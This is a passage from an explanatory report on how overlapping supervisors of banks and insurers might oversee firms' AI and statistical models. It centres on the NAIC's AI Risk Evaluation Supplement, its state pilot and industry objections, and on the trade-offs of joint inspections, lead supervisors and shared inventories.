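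A badly written agreement can even weaken a second supervisor. Washington Mutual's collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history. The bank's main supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision, and the FDIC, which insured its deposits, was the backup. According to *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), a review by the inspectors general of the Treasury and the FDIC, an agreement between the agencies required the FDIC to show that the bank posed a heightened risk before it could conduct its own examination, but the FDIC needed information from the bank to show that.

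An information gateway lets supervisors share information that a secrecy law would otherwise bar them from sharing, which a memorandum can't do. The ECB asked for a gateway so that it could pass its findings to the authorities that enforce the AI Act. But a gateway only permits sharing, so officials still have to notice that a document matters to another authority. That authority also needs a mandate to act on the document, and the CFPB no longer has one for unintentional discrimination.

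Appointing a lead supervisor is the most direct answer to Buzbee's problem, because everyone knows who has to act first, and it gives the firm one main point of contact. But the other supervisors may stop looking. If they rely on the lead completely, the chance of missing the fault goes back to 20%, and the extra supervisors add only cost. A duty to act if the lead hasn't done so within a certain time would give them a reason to keep checking.

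In a joint inspection, examiners from both authorities visit the firm together. They can question the same managers, look at the same test results and notice early if their demands conflict. For the imaginary bank, that could prevent one authority from ordering a stricter cut-off a year before the other orders more approvals in group B. But examiners who work together can come to share a mistaken view. They could reduce this risk by collecting the evidence together but writing their conclusions separately before comparing them.

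When the authorities still disagree, they need a rule for breaking the deadlock. The stricter order could prevail, which works if the PRA wants to cap an AI agent's payments at £1,000 and the FCA wants a cap of £500. It doesn't work for the credit model's cut-off, because raising it is stricter about losses but harsher on applicants, so neither order is simply the stricter one. Someone else, such as a minister or a court, would have to decide. The authorities also need a deadline, because a faulty model may remain in use while they argue. If their aims really conflict, no such rule can spare both groups from harm.

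### One questionnaire for two kinds of examiner

These tools are of little use for a model that one of the supervisors doesn't know about. US insurance regulators have been trying to solve this problem with a shared questionnaire and model inventory.

States supervise insurers in the United States. A state's insurance department carries out financial examinations, which are prudential, and market conduct examinations, which cover the treatment of customers. One commissioner is responsible for both, but the examinations follow different handbooks and often happen at different times.

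The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the states coordinate, designed one set of questions for both kinds of examiner. It was originally called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, but the NAIC renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that it isn't a certification, a rating system or a new law. Version 5.0, in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), has four parts:

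- Exhibit A counts the insurer's AI systems and models;
- Exhibit B covers how the insurer governs them, including those from outside suppliers;
- Exhibit C covers individual high-risk models;
- Exhibit D covers the data that goes into them.

The first part lists 13 business areas, such as marketing, claims and reserves. In each area, the insurer counts the models that directly affect consumers and, separately, the models with a material financial impact. Regulators can also request an inventory that describes both kinds of impact for each model.

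Suppose an insurer uses one model to estimate repair costs, both to make offers to claimants and to set aside money for future claims. The model estimates a year's repairs at $45 million, 10% below their true cost of $50 million. If claimants accept the low offers, they lose $5 million and the insurer's accounts look healthy. If they successfully dispute the offers, the insurer has to find $5 million that it didn't set aside. A financial examiner might not notice the problem until the disputes began. With the inventory, the examiner could see from the start that the model also determines what customers receive, and could tell a colleague in market conduct.

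The NAIC's count includes simple models as well as advanced ones, with separate columns for generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. The working group had left these out of an earlier draft, much as the ECB wanted the EU to exempt plain regressions from its high-risk rules. Version 5.0 warns that these models can also cause unfair discrimination. The regulators rejected an industry proposal to exclude algorithms that don't make decisions themselves, because such algorithms can still influence the people who do.

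### The argument over a joint tool

In comments the NAIC collected, insurance industry representatives argued that the two examinations have different purposes, procedures, timelines and legal authority. They thought the draft was better suited to studying effects on consumers, and proposed a separate tool for financial examinations that would focus on the insurer's overall operations and financial strength.

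Regulators debated this at a meeting in December 2025, recorded in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2025). Matt Gendron of Rhode Island said that financial risk is inextricably linked to potential consumer harm. Jamie Walker of Texas saw value in one tool for both kinds of examiner. The regulators also didn't have the resources to develop two. NAIC staff member Miguel Romero said the group had considered splitting the tool later.

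The industry's objection has some merit. A financial examiner mostly cares about models that could cost the insurer a lot of money, while a market conduct examiner may care about a model that puts little of the insurer's money at risk but treats a small group badly. In response, the NAIC counts the two kinds of model separately and lets examiners remove questions that don't concern them. This seems a reasonable compromise, because both examiners can work from the same basic facts while focusing on different risks.

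At the meeting, the group also considered a kind of lead-supervisor rule proposed by the Committee of Annuity Insurers. States other than an insurer's home or lead state would use the tool only for harm to consumers and leave financial risk to the home or lead state. Walker thought this described how financial regulation already works. Others thought the proposed paragraph was unnecessary, and the group agreed to refer instead to the NAIC's handbooks, which already guide coordination.

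### How the pilot went

Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began testing the questionnaire in March 2026, and their staff met nearly every week. Some states added the questions to examinations they had already planned, while others sent a separate questionnaire. In July the NAIC reported that some states hadn't yet sent any questions because they were waiting for scheduled examinations. The states also coordinated which companies to include, according to NAIC (2026). Florida's representative, Nicole Crockett, said the pilot had been effective because of strong collaboration between states.

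The working group surveyed the participating insurers until the end of September and planned to put a final version up for adoption in November. NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* summarizes the changes that led to version 5.0. Insurers had found some terms unclear, so the new version distinguishes an AI system from an AI model and defines a direct consumer impact. It also makes explicit the request for a model inventory, which earlier drafts had only implied, and adds questions about explaining a model's decisions and overseeing models from outside suppliers. These changes should make the answers easier to compare, but they don't show how many faulty models the questions helped examiners find.

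At the December meeting, regulators agreed that the questionnaire's section on high-risk systems would rely on each insurer's own assessment of which of its systems were high-risk, although they could ask how the insurer had reached it. If the insurer wrongly rated its repair-cost model low-risk, both examiners would start from the same mistake, like two bank supervisors given the same misleading report.

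Edin Imsirovic of the insurer rating agency AM Best told the working group that when insurers are asked about governance, their most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. Most say this in conversation, and he has seen little documentation of it. If two examiners hear the same assurance, they learn no more than one would. Imsirovic suggested that a company should be able to produce an example of a person changing the system's result or stopping the process.

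An inventory can also go out of date without anybody changing a model. Imsirovic cited UK AI Security Institute tests in which AI models performed 59% better on simulated cyberattacks when given ten times as much computation, with no retraining. An insurer could similarly make a claims agent riskier by giving it more time or wider permissions, and the agent's name in the inventory would stay the same.

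Collecting inventories also wouldn't automatically reveal that many insurers depend on one supplier. The supplier's name isn't among the seven details the inventory request specifies for each model, though other parts of the questionnaire cover vendors. The NAIC is working on suppliers separately. Its *Exposure Document Index* (2026) lists a draft framework for vendors of pricing and underwriting models, which is open for comment until December 30.

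A shared incident report would complement the inventory. When an AI system fails, the firm would describe the failure once and send the report to every interested supervisor. If 30 firms reported the same error, supervisors could trace it to one model. The NAIC is drafting a similar framework for coordinating responses to cybersecurity events. But a firm can report only what it notices, so the reports would rarely include wrongful refusals of credit.

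### The cost to firms

Before the pilot began, insurance trade groups complained in a joint letter that participation was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* reports that they also objected to the pilot having no fixed duration and to the use of one tool in either kind of examination.

An insurer has to provide up to 104 numbers, eight counts for each of 13 areas of business, before it describes a single model. If 12 states each wanted a separate version, the total would be up to 1,248. The states might also choose different thresholds for a material financial impact, in which case the insurer couldn't just copy its answers from one version to the next.

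The NAIC tried to limit this by letting an insurer point to answers it has already given to any state. Regulators may accept those answers if they are still current and applicable. The American Council of Life Insurers wanted regulators to accept any answers from the previous 12 months unless they had a specific reason not to, but Dan Bumpus of Virginia objected that a company's operations can change too quickly for that.

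States can still ask their own questions. California took part in the pilot, and in November its insurance department separately asked insurers about their use of AI, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026) reported that insurers there would have to assess how AI could affect their finances. A Californian insurer might therefore have to describe the same repair-cost model three times.

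Reusing answers saves money but makes the supervisors less independent, because 12 states that rely on the same answer can all make the same mistake. It makes sense for supervisors to share facts that don't depend on judgment, such as which models exist and who uses them. They could then use the time saved to run separate tests of the models that worry them most.

### The case against overlap

Opponents of overlap can argue that one well-staffed supervisor would be better than two weak ones. If a government creates the second supervisor by splitting the first one's staff, each will probably miss more. Suppose the original supervisor missed 20% of faults and each of the two new ones misses 35%. If they work independently, both miss the same fault about 12% of the time, so the public is still better off. If each misses 50%, both miss the same fault 25% of the time, and the public would have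 been better off with the original supervisor. Nobody has measured these rates for AI models, and a government would need to know them to tell which arrangement would miss fewer faults.

Overlap also makes it harder to assign blame. After a failure, each supervisor can say that it expected the other to act, and a legislature may have trouble deciding which one to reform. A single supervisor can't use that excuse, but clear responsibility doesn't ensure good supervision, as the failure of Northern Rock showed.

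Two supervisors will also raise more false alarms than one. Suppose each wrongly objects to 5% of sound models, and their errors are independent. If either can order a bank to stop using a model, about 10% of sound models will be wrongly stopped. Requiring both to agree would reduce that to 0.25%, but a faulty model would then stay in use if either supervisor missed the fault. That would happen 36% of the time, compared with 20% for a single supervisor.

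It may be better to let either supervisor order more tests, since these cost a bank less than withdrawing the model. The two would need to agree on a withdrawal only when the fault threatens both the bank and its customers. A conduct supervisor shouldn't need a prudential supervisor's consent to stop a profitable model that treats borrowers unfairly.
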